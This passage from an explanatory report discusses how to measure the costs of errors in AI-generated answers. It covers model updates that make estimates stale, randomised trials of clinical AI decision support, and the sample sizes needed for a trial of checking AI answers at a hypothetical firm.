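Even a good estimate goes out of date when the AI provider replaces the model. Trout and colleagues note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. They also cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold in a year. They therefore recommend repeating tests often, for example every quarter.

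If the hypothetical firm's model changed every six months, each version would answer only 500 questions, so the firm could never collect 6,000 audited answers from one version. Combining versions would give a larger sample, but an average of past models may be a poor guide to the current one.

Severity records should remain useful after a model update, because the cost of a wrong tax figure depends mostly on the firm's business. Records of the consultant's results should remain useful too. Error rates, stated confidence and the correlation between errors need new measurements. Detection rates may too, if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

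The firm could keep 200 past questions with verified answers and test each new version of the model on them the day it arrives. This would quickly reveal a large drop in accuracy. But the test might make a better model look safer than it is in practice, because employees may start asking it harder questions.

### A trial of cumulative costs

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without the AI system, which records alone can't. The closest examples come from medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool that commented on their decisions. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, but patients' reports of how they fared did not differ significantly between the two groups.

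Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, not a significant difference. Reviewers who didn't know which group they were judging rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group.

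The tool may have improved decisions that made no difference to patients within two weeks. The trial may also have been too small. A trial would need about 51,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-sixth reduction in a 2% failure rate, even if their outcomes were independent.

A trial of the costs of AI answers could randomly assign employees to four groups. One group would ask a consultant, another would use the AI system as they liked, a third would see flags on doubtful answers, and a fourth would have to check every answer. Randomizing by employee is better than randomizing by question, because someone who sees flags on some answers may become more careful with all of them.

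The trial should last at least a year, so that employees have time to gain or lose trust in the system, and researchers should follow the decisions for several more months to catch mistakes that are discovered late. The main result would be the total cost per question, including fees, staff time and losses. Researchers should count all employees in their assigned groups, even those who ignored the group's rules. Otherwise, a required check would look more effective than it is, because only the careful employees would be counted. Auditors who don't know which group an answer came from should grade a random sample of answers after employees have acted on them, because an earlier audit would prevent some of the losses the trial is meant to measure.

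If every error cost the hypothetical firm $400, checking would save $11 an answer. A study would need about 600 answers in each of the two groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting that saving. It would need more if the same employee tended to make similar errors. With 100 answers per employee and a correlation of only 0.01 between errors by the same employee, the number would double.

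Rare, large losses are a much bigger obstacle. With the rare $35,050 losses, checking would still save $11 an answer on average, but the trial would need about 48,000 answers in each group. Filling both groups would take a year of answers from almost 100 firms of this size.

A smaller trial could count the wrong answers employees act on in each group and multiply those counts by loss severities from pooled records. This would require only a few thousand answers, but the estimate would hold only if losses fall in proportion to the wrong actions prevented. In the Kenyan trial, better decisions did not measurably improve outcomes.
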